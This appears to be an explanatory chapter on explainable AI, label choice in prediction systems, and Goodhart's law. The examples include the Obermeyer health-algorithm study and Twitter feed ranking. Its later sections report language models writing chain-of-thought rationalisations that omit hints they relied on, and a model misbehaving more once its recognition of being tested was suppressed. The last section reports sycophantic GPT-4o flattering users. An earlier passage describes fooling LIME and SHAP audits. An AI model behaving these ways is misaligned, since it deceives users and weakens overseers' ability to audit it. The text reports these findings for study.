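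### What would have changed the decision

A loan applicant may care less about how much each factor contributed to her score than about what would have got her the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose telling her what would have got her the loan. In their example, a bank refused someone a loan because her annual income was £30,000, but would have granted it if her income had been £45,000. A counterfactual explanation gives the values that led to the score and other values that would have led to a different score, with everything else the same. Ideally, it changes as little as possible.

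Counterfactual explanations are meant to help people understand a decision, contest it if it looks wrong, and find out what to change next time. The bank does not have to reveal its code or describe the inside of the model. A counterfactual also includes the effects of interactions between factors, because it comes from the model's output for the changed case. The person with a 60% risk learns that a normal income would have lowered it to 30%.

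There are usually many counterfactuals for a single loan refusal, and somebody has to choose among them. An extra £15,000 of income might have changed the decision, but so might asking for a smaller loan or having a different postcode. The smallest change may be one the applicant can't make, such as being three years older. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend giving several counterfactuals, chosen with regard to what the person can change. The bank still chooses which ones to give, and it would probably rather talk about income than postcodes. It could hide its use of postcodes by giving only other counterfactuals, all of them true.

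Holding everything else the same is also unrealistic. If she takes a new job to earn £45,000, her time with her employer drops to zero, and the model may count that against her. Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating such changes together, but they claim only that a counterfactual describes the model, not cause and effect in the world. It also describes only the current model, so an applicant who acts on it may find that retraining has changed the model's requirements.

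Lenders, by contrast, worry that applicants will use the advice to game the model. *Transparency and Accountability*, a textbook chapter on building machine-learning systems, describes people who temporarily move money into an account because they know the model looks at the balance. It recommends preferring inputs with a causal link to the outcome. For example, if the bank rewards people for paying their bills on time, applicants who try to game the model have to pay on time.

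### When explanations disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a refused loan for which one method showed that a bankruptcy had contributed to the refusal, while another showed that it had favoured approval.

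The interviewees expected different methods to agree on which inputs mattered most, in what order and in which direction, but not to produce the same numbers, because the methods measure different things. Krishna and colleagues turned these expectations into measures. The simplest is the share of top inputs that two explanations have in common. If each lists five and three appear in both, the agreement is 0.6. The researchers compared six explanation methods on four real datasets and found that the methods often disagreed, across several types of model.

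They then showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. The survey was small, but it suggests that a bank's explanation of a refusal may depend on which explanation method its analyst prefers.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree about it more often. Analysts then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often, but an explanation can still be wrong when methods agree, because they can share the same mistake.

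A dishonest developer can also exploit these methods. Krishna and colleagues cite work in which Slack and others fooled both LIME and SHAP. Both methods create artificial cases, which often look unlike any real applicant. A developer can add a component that recognises these cases and sends them to a harmless model, while sending real applicants to a discriminatory one. The explanation then describes the harmless model. An auditor who tests only with artificial cases could miss this, so auditors should also compare decisions on real applications.

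### What an attribution cannot tell an applicant

Researchers may not be able to settle this disagreement by working out which method is best. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for some purposes, a class of methods including the popular SHAP and Integrated Gradients can do no better than guessing.

The idea is easiest to see with a model that uses only income. The attributions must add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average for a comparison group, a property called completeness. With one input, the attribution equals that difference. If the applicant earns £30,000 and scores 0.81, and the comparison group averages 0.70, the attribution for income is +0.11. Suppose the score rises with income around £30,000 in one model and falls in another. Both models can give her 0.81, and both can average 0.70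 because of how they score people who earn much more or much less. The attribution is +0.11 in both, so she cannot tell from it whether earning a little more would help.

Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to models with many inputs. They imagine a person who uses attributions to test whether a model behaves in a certain way near a given case. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the behaviour when it is there, and specificity is the chance of correctly finding that it is not, each for the least favourable model. For any method that is complete and also linear (if a model merely adds up separate effects, each input gets the attribution it would have had alone), they prove that

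specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Someone who ignores the model and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both, which reaches this limit. The proof requires models whose outputs can vary freely away from the case in question, as those of neural networks can. It does not apply to linear models, for which most attribution methods work.

To test whether this worst-case result matters in practice, the team trained ten neural networks on each of several standard datasets and compared the attributions with what the networks did when an input changed. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. LIME and methods based on the model's local slope could do better on simple tables of data, but every method was about as good as chance on images.

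*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents another impossibility result, which covers much simpler functions with a single group of correlated inputs. It proposes attributing the output to groups of inputs as well as to single ones. In the bank's example, the explanation could then include a separate entry of 20 points for low income combined with a past default.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model many times to find out. If the applicant wants to know whether more income would help, the bank can enter incomes of £31,000, £32,000 and so on, and compare the scores. This is cruder than a Shapley value, but it answers her question directly. SHAP still correctly accounts for the gap between her score and an average, but it can mislead someone who treats that account as advice.

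### Models simple enough to read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks that for important decisions, organisations such as banks and courts should use models that people can read, so that they don't need any of these methods. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that an explanation which matched a complex model in every case would make the complex model unnecessary. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong about some cases, and the person reading it can't tell which ones.

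Rudin's best-known example is a three-line rule list for the COMPAS data. It predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. She reports that this is about as accurate as COMPAS, which is a trade secret and may use over a hundred facts about a defendant. A defendant could check the rule list by hand and notice if the court had his age wrong.

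Multiplicity gives her argument some support. If many models of a dataset are almost equally accurate, there is a good chance that one of them is simple. A developer loses little by searching for it, so it is hard to defend a bank that never tried.

The argument for readable models is weaker for data such as X-rays, where a single pixel means nothing by itself, than for columns of facts that a person can weigh, such as age and previous offences. Lundberg and Lee treated it as common experience that complex models are often the most accurate on large modern datasets, and few patients would want a readable model that missed more tumours. Ribeiro and colleagues observe that even a linear model is impossible to follow when hundreds of inputs contribute significantly. Being able to read a model also does not guarantee that people will catch its errors. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment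 in which supposedly interpretable models made users worse at doing so.

A readable rule can still be a bad one. The rule list doesn't explain why the police arrest young men more often. The four linear models that gave conflicting results for everyone were all simple, and Robodebt's formula was even simpler. Rudin's approach only makes such faults easier to find.

### Does a language model's reasoning give its reasons?

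Large language models, which generate text piece by piece, are too big for anyone to read as a list of rules. But many of them write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If a bank used one to assess a loan application, the chain of thought might include a line about the applicant's rent being too high a share of her income. If the bank then refused the loan, that line would seem to give her the reason she wants.

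A model's chain of thought gives a person the actual reason for a decision only if it is faithful, meaning that it accurately represents how the model reached its answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes two ways a chain of thought can be unfaithful. It may include considerations that played no part in the answer, or leave out something that did.

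Researchers usually test whether a chain of thought omits an influence on the answer by planting a hint. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then repeat it with a remark that the user believes the answer is C. If the answer changes to C, the remark probably caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that models often gave plausible reasons for answers influenced by such hints without acknowledging the hints. Developers have since trained "reasoning models" to work through problems at length. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that these models mentioned the hint in less than 20% of the cases where they had relied on it.

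That is still an improvement on models without such training. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts, though the researchers used only one type of hint and one set of exam questions. The paper also reviews earlier experiments on Anthropic's Claude models, in which researchers cut the models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it to see whether the answer changed. It concludes that a model's faithfulness varies with the task and the structure of the reasoning.

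A low score on tests that use hints may not predict how faithful a model's written reasoning is on hard problems. A model can use a hint without reasoning, but it may need to write down the steps to finish a long calculation. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies which found that the chain of thought tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task well. But it also cites work by Boppana and colleagues (2026) in which models kept writing out reasoning long after they had settled on an answer. A routine loan application may well be closer to the easy tasks, where the written reasoning is least informative.

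*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets out three conditions for a faithful chain of thought. The reasoning should be sufficient, so that someone could tell the answer from it alone; complete, so that it includes everything in the prompt that affects the answer; and necessary, so that altering it alters the answer. The last condition catches rationalisations, because if a model decided from an applicant's postcode and then wrote a persuasive paragraph about her rent, altering that paragraph would not change the decision. To measure these properties, the researchers block the model's access to the prompt or to the reasoning and compare its answers.

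Someone who cannot see inside a model can still use counterfactuals to test the reasoning it writes. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, describes changing the factors in the prompt that the reasoning presents as decisive and running the model again. If the bank halves an applicant's rent in the file and the model still refuses her, the rent was not decisive. A real reason can fail this test, however, when a second reason would have been enough by itself. *Position* also suggests using such tests as a training signal, so that models learn to write reasoning that passes them. It is harder to know whether a model trained this way would be faithful about matters the tests never covered. Developers who monitor agents by reading their chain of thought also depend on the answer.

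### Looking at internal representations

Researchers also study a language model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, instead of relying on what the model writes about itself. They look for patterns in the activations that go with a particular concept, then strengthen or suppress a pattern and see whether the output changes. Without this second step, they would know only that the concept is present in the model, not whether it affects the answer.

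Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic applied the approach to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found a pattern for Texas at an intermediate stage. They replaced it with the pattern for California, and the model output Sacramento. They also had the model add 36 and 59, and traced one path that estimated the sum and another that computed its last digit. The model's answer was correct, but when they asked how it had done the sum, its explanation was the method taught in school, carrying the one, which didn't match the paths they had traced.

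This is stronger evidence than a hint test, because it shows what the model did as well as what it failed to mention, but gathering it is slow. Lindsey and colleagues said that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they had to study a simplified stand-in that does not always behave like the original model. Later in 2025, Anthropic used related techniques to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. When its researchers suppressed patterns associated with recognising an artificial test, the model misbehaved more often in some tests.

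By 2026, researchers were combining this kind of evidence with tests of the chain of thought. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* criticises the earlier hint and error-insertion studies for leaving out internal representations. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* measures how much an answer depends on the prompt and how much on the written reasoning. For a bank, the most promising use may be to check a specific suspicion. An auditor with full access to the model could look for a pattern inside it linked to applicants' ethnicity and suppress that pattern to see whether decisions changed, even if the written reasoning never mentioned ethnicity. If nothing changed, the model might be ignoring ethnicity, or the auditor might have found the wrong pattern.

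## How does the training objective shape decisions?

Hospitals across the United States used a system that gave Black patients less help than equally ill White patients. Its developers had left race out of the inputs, and its predictions were about as accurate for one group as for the other. The disparity came from the outcome they trained the model to predict, which they chose before there was a model to audit. An auditor could therefore search such a model for any trace of race, find none, and still miss the disparity.

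### What the computer minimises

To train a model, developers need a single number for how badly its predictions fit past cases. This number is the loss, and the training objective is to make it as small as possible. A common form is an average:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ wᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ; θ))

The sum runs over n past cases. For case *i*, xᵢ stands for the facts the model receives, yᵢ for the label, and f(xᵢ; θ) for the model's prediction with parameters θ. The function ℓ turns the gap between label and prediction into a penalty, and the weight wᵢ sets how much the case counts. The computer adjusts only θ, and people choose everything else.

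The label is usually a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the organisation cares about. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives the example of a bank that wants to know who is creditworthy but predicts who will miss a payment. A customer who forgot one payment and made it up a week later counts as a failure, even though the bank made money on her.

Developers also choose the sample, the cases that go into the sum. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that learned to rate patients with asthma as less likely than others to return to hospital. The records did show this pattern, because hospitals had tended to put asthma patients in intensive care, where better treatment lowered their risk. If a hospital relied on the model to decide who could do without intensive care, it would withhold the treatment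 that had lowered these patients' risk.

The last choice is how heavily to penalize each kind of error. Suppose 100 loan applicants have identical data, and 20 of them will default. The model has to make the same prediction for all of them. If every mistake adds one penalty point, predicting "repay" adds 20 points and predicting "default" adds 80, so the model learns to predict "repay". If the developers count each missed default five times, the penalty for "repay" rises to 100 points while the penalty for "default" stays at 80, so the model learns to predict "default" for all 100 people.

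Predictions also depend on how the training objective penalizes errors. If three similar patients cost a hospital $1,000, $1,000 and $10,000, penalizing the square of the error pushes the prediction towards their average, $4,000, while penalizing the absolute size of the error pushes it towards the middle value, $1,000. A developer may choose a penalty out of habit, without thinking of it as a decision about patients.

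### The sickest patients and the most expensive ones

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments with their doctors. Because these programmes are expensive, hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one such tool at a large academic hospital. They had unusually good access to the model's inputs, scores and label, and to records of what later happened to the patients. Wang and colleagues identify the tool as ImpactPro, which the company Optum sells.

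The software used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, to score each patient's risk for the following year. It was trained to predict each patient's total medical spending. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

Spending was an ordinary choice of label. Sicker people usually cost more, insurers already have spending data, and one aim of the programme was to save money. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms of this type, it also measured their accuracy by how well they predicted costs.

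Two people can need the same care and cost different amounts. Imagine two women with equally severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney disease and anaemia. One has a car, paid sick leave and a doctor she trusts, so she sees her specialists and costs her insurer $9,000 a year. The other works two jobs, takes two buses to the clinic and misses half her appointments, and she costs $7,200. If a model predicts both figures exactly and the hospital offers a nurse to anyone above $8,000, only the first woman gets one. Improving the model's accuracy would not help the second woman, because it already predicts her spending perfectly. If the model were trained to predict the number of illnesses instead, both women would score four.

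Obermeyer and colleagues found this pattern in the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. At the score that triggered automatic identification, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, anaemia, kidney failure and high blood pressure than White patients with the same score. Their medical spending was $1,801 a year lower than that of White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses.

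All of these patients had insurance, so lack of cover does not explain the gap. The researchers suggest that poverty makes it harder to get to a doctor or take time off work, and that discrimination and distrust also reduce the care Black patients receive. They cite a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when they were randomly assigned a Black doctor.

To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

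The hospital's doctors could have corrected for this, but they hardly did. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, which was not statistically distinguishable from the 18.3% expected if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random. If the doctors had picked the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores, the share would have been 26.9%.

### Changing the label

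The researchers then trained three new models on the hospital's own data, changing only the outcome each one predicted. For each model, they looked at the patients with the top 3% of scores.

| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
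| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A manager could defend any of these labels, and each model predicted the other outcomes reasonably well. Yet the proportion of Black patients nearly doubled from the first model to the last. If the hospital switched to the health model, it would find fewer of the most expensive patients. Whether that matters depends on whether the programme exists to save money or to treat illness. That decision belongs to the hospital's managers, but the software's developers had in effect made it for them.

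Obermeyer and colleagues took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on almost 3.7 million insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The two teams then kept the same inputs and training process but replaced the label with an index combining health and cost. The difference fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

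That was an experiment, and the plan in 2019 was to build the improvement into a future version. Outsiders can't easily tell how far this went. A 2023 study by Wang and colleagues included only systems still in use and lists healthcare costs as ImpactPro's target, but it relies on the 2019 findings for that target.

The case changed what researchers tell developers to check. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) includes a check on whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) re-examines the care-management programme to study which inputs such a model should use. For example, distance from a hospital might improve predictions of spending but reveal little about illness.

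Routine checking of algorithms has lagged behind their use. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) reports that there was still no agreed quantitative method for testing whether deployed models produce biased results. In *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* (2023), one organisation that pays for care said it used algorithms in almost every part of its business, from care management to marketing.

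### How a team arrives at a label

The hospital study shows the effects a label can have, but not how people choose one. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) examine that choice, drawing on six months inside an American e-commerce company where one of them worked as a data scientist. They follow a project at a subsidiary they call CarCorp, which collects the details of people with poor credit who want to finance a car and sells these "leads" to dealers.

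CarCorp's project manager wanted better leads so that dealers would keep paying for them. Some colleagues thought a good lead was someone with a good salary, and others thought it was someone who wanted a car the dealer had in stock. They eventually agreed that a lead was good if the dealer could arrange finance for that person. Dealers had different approval rules, so the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to approve them.

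The data scientists then found that few dealers shared their approval decisions. Credit scores seemed the next best option, but CarCorp had them for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges that differed between suppliers. While a data scientist was trying to reconcile the ranges, the business analysts mentioned that people with scores above 500 were much more likely to get finance. Their claim came from earlier market analysis and, to some extent, word of mouth. Using 500 as a cutoff made the work easier, so the team set out to predict whether a person's score was above it.

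Each step was a reasonable response to missing data, but together the steps changed who might get a car. Under the matching version, a person with a score of 480 could still reach a dealer who had financed people like her before, whereas under the second version CarCorp might never pass on her details. Passi and Barocas do not claim that matching was fairer overall, because it would also have copied any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions. The team did not explicitly debate either concern, and the project was shaped by the data they had and the price of the data they lacked.

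The model never reached customers. Many leads had credit scores between 476 and 525, on both sides of the cut-off, and in that range the best attempts did only slightly better than chance. The team considered buying more data but would have had to pay for it before finding out whether it helped, and the company halted the project two months later. This is one project at one company, although Passi and Barocas say they saw similar dynamics in others. If the model had worked, its documentation might well have recorded the target "credit score above 500" but not the dealers' decisions it replaced.

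### Why a good test score cannot reveal a bad target

Developers test a model on cases they kept out of training, using the same formula for the loss, so the label yᵢ is the same proxy as in training. The model predicts $7,200 for the woman who cost $7,200, and its measured error is zero. More test data would give the same result. Passi and Barocas point out that if the test data have the same labelling errors as the training data, nobody can tell from the results where the model goes wrong.

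A check for racial bias can miss the problem if it uses the same proxy as the model. At the median score, Black patients at the hospital went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, so judged by cost, the software treated them almost equally. An explanation method such as SHAP would not have exposed the problem either. It might have shown, correctly, that a patient's low spending the previous year reduced her score, but a hospital manager who had bought a model to predict spending would not have found that odd.

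The division of work also helps to hide the choice of target. According to *FairTargetSim* (2024), developers may take the target as given and focus on data quality and accuracy, while managers often do not know that the definition of the target affects fairness. Each group can assume that the other has dealt with it, much as DEWR's lawyers and policy staff did with the word "may".

One remedy is to check whether the target also predicts related outcomes, which *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* describes as a test of predictive validity. Spending would probably have passed this test, because the top 3% of patients by predicted cost had 10.5% of all active chronic conditions, more than three times their share. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) likewise argues that a conventional validity test would have approved cost as a label. Comparing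 the health of Black and White patients with equal scores, using a measure of illness that did not depend on spending, exposed the fault.

Developers can make such comparisons early. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tests a method called AEquity on the same three candidate labels (total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions). The paper reports that a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, was enough to identify the least biased label.

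All of these checks need a second measure. Hospitals can use blood tests, but courts find it harder to get such a measure because nobody has a full record of crimes. Tools such as COMPAS therefore predict new arrests, which depend partly on how closely the police watch each neighbourhood. If a model gives a man a high score and the police arrest him again, the prediction counts as correct, even if his neighbour committed the same offence and nobody noticed.

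### Should organisations predict individuals' futures at all?

Wang and colleagues think better labels will not fix most of these systems. They use the term "predictive optimisation" for decisions about individuals that rest on machine-learned predictions of their future, such as a college admitting the applicants with the highest predicted first-year grades. The term does not cover a college's fixed minimum test score, or Robodebt, which used no machine learning and made no predictions.

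Researchers reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples of automated decision systems, and examined eight in detail, including COMPAS and ImpactPro. They argue that all eight share seven flaws. One is a mismatch between the training target and the real goal. Another is that people adapt their behaviour to whatever the system measures, which gets worse when an organisation keeps tuning the system to that measure.

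Their most basic criticism is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. Suppose one patient has a 60% chance of an emergency admission, which a nurse's help would reduce to 55%. Another has a 40% chance, which the same help would reduce to 20%. A hospital that ranks patients by risk gives the nurse to the first, although the second would benefit four times as much. The care-management programme also depended on the assumption that patients with the greatest needs would gain most. Changing the label from cost to illness brings the prediction closer to need but does not test this assumption.

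They also argue that social outcomes are hard to predict, whatever the method. In one study they cite, a model with two inputs did nearly as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137. Tools used outside the courts can also perform poorly. The health software company Epic claimed that its tool for predicting sepsis scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Outside researchers measured it at 0.63, but only after hundreds of hospitals had used it.

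Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate", so developers should have to justify each one before using it. The abstract of the journal version (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) claims that predictive optimisation fails on its own terms. They accept that the demand for justification should depend on the stakes, and that a travel agency predicting who wants a holiday raises little concern.

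The evidence is uneven. For Velogica, which scores applicants for life insurance, the entries for all seven flaws are partial, meaning they rest on studies of similar systems or on the paper's own analysis. The paper attributes this partly to companies' secrecy, which is plausible. But because the evidence is partial, the seven flaws are more useful as questions for a developer than as proof that a given system has failed.

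One defense of prediction is that many policy decisions need only a forecast, as Jon Kleinberg and three co-authors, two of whom also worked on the hospital study, argued in 2015. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know only whether it will rain, because the umbrella does not change the weather. Wang and colleagues answer that they found no real problem in which a forecast alone was enough to find the best intervention. A second defense is that finding the best intervention is a demanding standard, and a hospital can improve on its present choices without meeting it, as the experiments with labels suggest.

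The other reply, from Johnson and Zhang, is that the usual alternative, eligibility rules written by officials, is worse. They argue that officials often have vague goals, rely on crude cut-offs and add categories to please organised groups, and seldom test whether the rules work. Wang and colleagues respond that officials could test the rules, and that simple numerical formulas can be about as accurate as machine learning on a range of tasks. The point about formulas is a good argument against complex models, but it is less persuasive against prediction itself, since developers may well derive a simple formula from the same data and the same proxy.

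The two sides disagree more about terminology than about what to do. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), Liu, Raji and colleagues, a group that includes all four critics, value prediction only as far as it leads to better decisions. Wang and colleagues suggest a partial lottery for cases where nobody can predict well who will succeed, in which a college sets a minimum standard and draws names from those who meet it.

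An organisation can also direct help to whole groups, such as schools or neighbourhoods, without scoring anyone. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) describes a mathematical model by Shirali and colleagues in which choosing individuals works better than choosing groups only when inequality between the groups is low and the budget is high. If that holds for care management, a health system that can afford only a few nurses in a city with very unequal districts might do as well by placing them in clinics in the poorest districts as by scoring individual patients.

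## What happens when a system is tuned to a measurable target?

Developers choose a label before training, but tuning a system usually continues for as long as it is in use. Its managers try changes and keep the ones that do best on some measure, such as clicks, user ratings or money recovered. This measure, the system's optimisation target, is a proxy like a label, and it may be a good one at first. Tuning makes it less reliable because some of the changes managers keep are real improvements, while others only raise the score.

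In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that, in monetary policy, a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025). Goodhart's law is now usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which is too strong, as a small calculation shows.

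### Picking the best of a hundred

Suppose a bank writes 100 versions of a reminder letter to late payers and tries each on a few hundred customers. Each version has a true quality V, how well it would work if the bank sent it to everyone. The trial gives a measured quality M = V + E, where E is the effect of chance in which customers got that version. Assume V and E are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.

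The variances of V and E add up to 2, so M has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.51 on average, so the highest-scoring letter scores about 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. Quality and luck contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average half of any letter's score is luck, and the highest-scoring letter's true quality is only about 1.77.

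| Versions tested | Average score of the winner | Average true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

Testing 1,000 versions instead of 10 raises the winning letter's score by 2.4 points but its true quality by only 1.2. The bank still benefits from testing more letters, and the measure remains useful.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished in 2018. The one here is "regressional", and it seems the easiest to deal with, because a statistician can estimate how much to lower the scores. If the bank halves every score, it will no longer expect too much of the winning letter, but it will still pick the same one.

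The other mechanisms can do more damage. A relationship may hold over the usual range and fail at the extremes. A weekly reminder may work better than a monthly one, but an hourly reminder would not. The measure may also correlate with the goal without causing it. If customers who bank online pay more punctually, forcing everyone online won't necessarily make the others more punctual. Finally, people may game the measure, like the loan applicants who briefly top up their accounts.

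The harm from over-tuning depends largely on how often the measure is wrong by a very large amount. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove this in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* by examining the "tail" of the discrepancy between measure and goal. They call Goodhart's law weak when further tuning is useless for the true goal, and strong when it is harmful.

Suppose each version of the letter has a 1% chance of containing a threat of legal action that the bank has no right to take. The threat adds 10 points to the letter's score because frightened customers pay at once, but it takes 5 points off the letter's true quality because of the complaints and compensation that follow. If the bank tests 10 letters, there is about a 10% chance that at least one contains the threat, and the winner's true quality averages about 0.5. If it tests 100, the chance rises to 63%, and when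 a letter does contain the threat, it almost always wins. The winner's average true quality falls to about −2.4, even though its average score rises.

### Ranking a feed by engagement

Social media companies earn money from advertising, so they want to keep users entertained. As *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out, that goal is too general for choosing which post to show a user next. Companies therefore rank posts by predicted engagement, such as clicks, likes and replies. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would stay on a tweet for at least two minutes.

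People may engage with a tweet because they value it or because it annoys them. To separate the two, Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023 (*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, 2025). They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all of these tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. On average, 2.35 of the ten tweets appeared in both feeds, according to Milli and colleagues' 2023 preprint.

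The table shows how the engagement feed differed from the chronological one, measured in standard deviations of each rating in the chronological feed. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| What participants rated | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 |
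| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Twitter's own experiments found that the engagement feed made people spend more time on the site, so the algorithm was doing well on its target. But users valued the tweets it selected only slightly more than those in a plain list of recent tweets, and they valued the political tweets it selected less than those in the plain list. The result for political tweets looks like the strong form of Goodhart's law.

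The researchers also built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets that person most wanted to see, out of the roughly twenty they had rated. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, almost entirely because it left out tweets from the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed. Stated preferences are therefore a proxy too, and a company that tuned its feed to them might leave users hearing even less from people they disagree with. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets reduced hostility without this side effect.

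The study is limited because it covered only one point in time, its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and a platform has far more than twenty tweets to choose from. Milli and colleagues also cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram, lasting up to three months, which found that the ranking algorithm had no significant effect on how people felt about the other party. The audit is good evidence of what the algorithm selected, but weaker evidence of how it affected people.

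*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) suggests how the gap might grow. The researchers recruited 715 American users of X in autumn 2024 and asked them about their values, such as tradition or caring for others. They used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts, then compared each person's ranking of values with what appeared in their feed. A correlation of 1 would mean the same ranking, and −1 the reverse. The correlation was 0.30 for posts from accounts people followed, but −0.15 for the values the algorithm promoted within those posts. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

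Epstein and colleagues think replies may be responsible. People tended to like and repost posts that fitted their values, but the posts they replied to fitted less well, and those Democrats replied to went slightly against their values. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. If someone replies to a post to attack it, the algorithm shows her more posts like it, which gives her more to attack. The researchers say this explanation still needs a causal test, and their data on participants' own engagement came from only 149 people.

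### A chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings

Users of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT can rate its answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind the chatbot, that it had trained partly on these ratings. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

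OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, the developers' software rates them, and training makes the highly rated kinds of response more likely. The rating combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Developers set the weight of each signal.

The thumbs-up data was an additional signal, and it seemed a sensible one because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But a user who asks whether to quit her job tonight may well reward an answer that calls her brave, and she rates it before she finds out how things go. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company focused too much on short-term feedback. The second account adds that the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI's early assessment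 is that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Neither account reports an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

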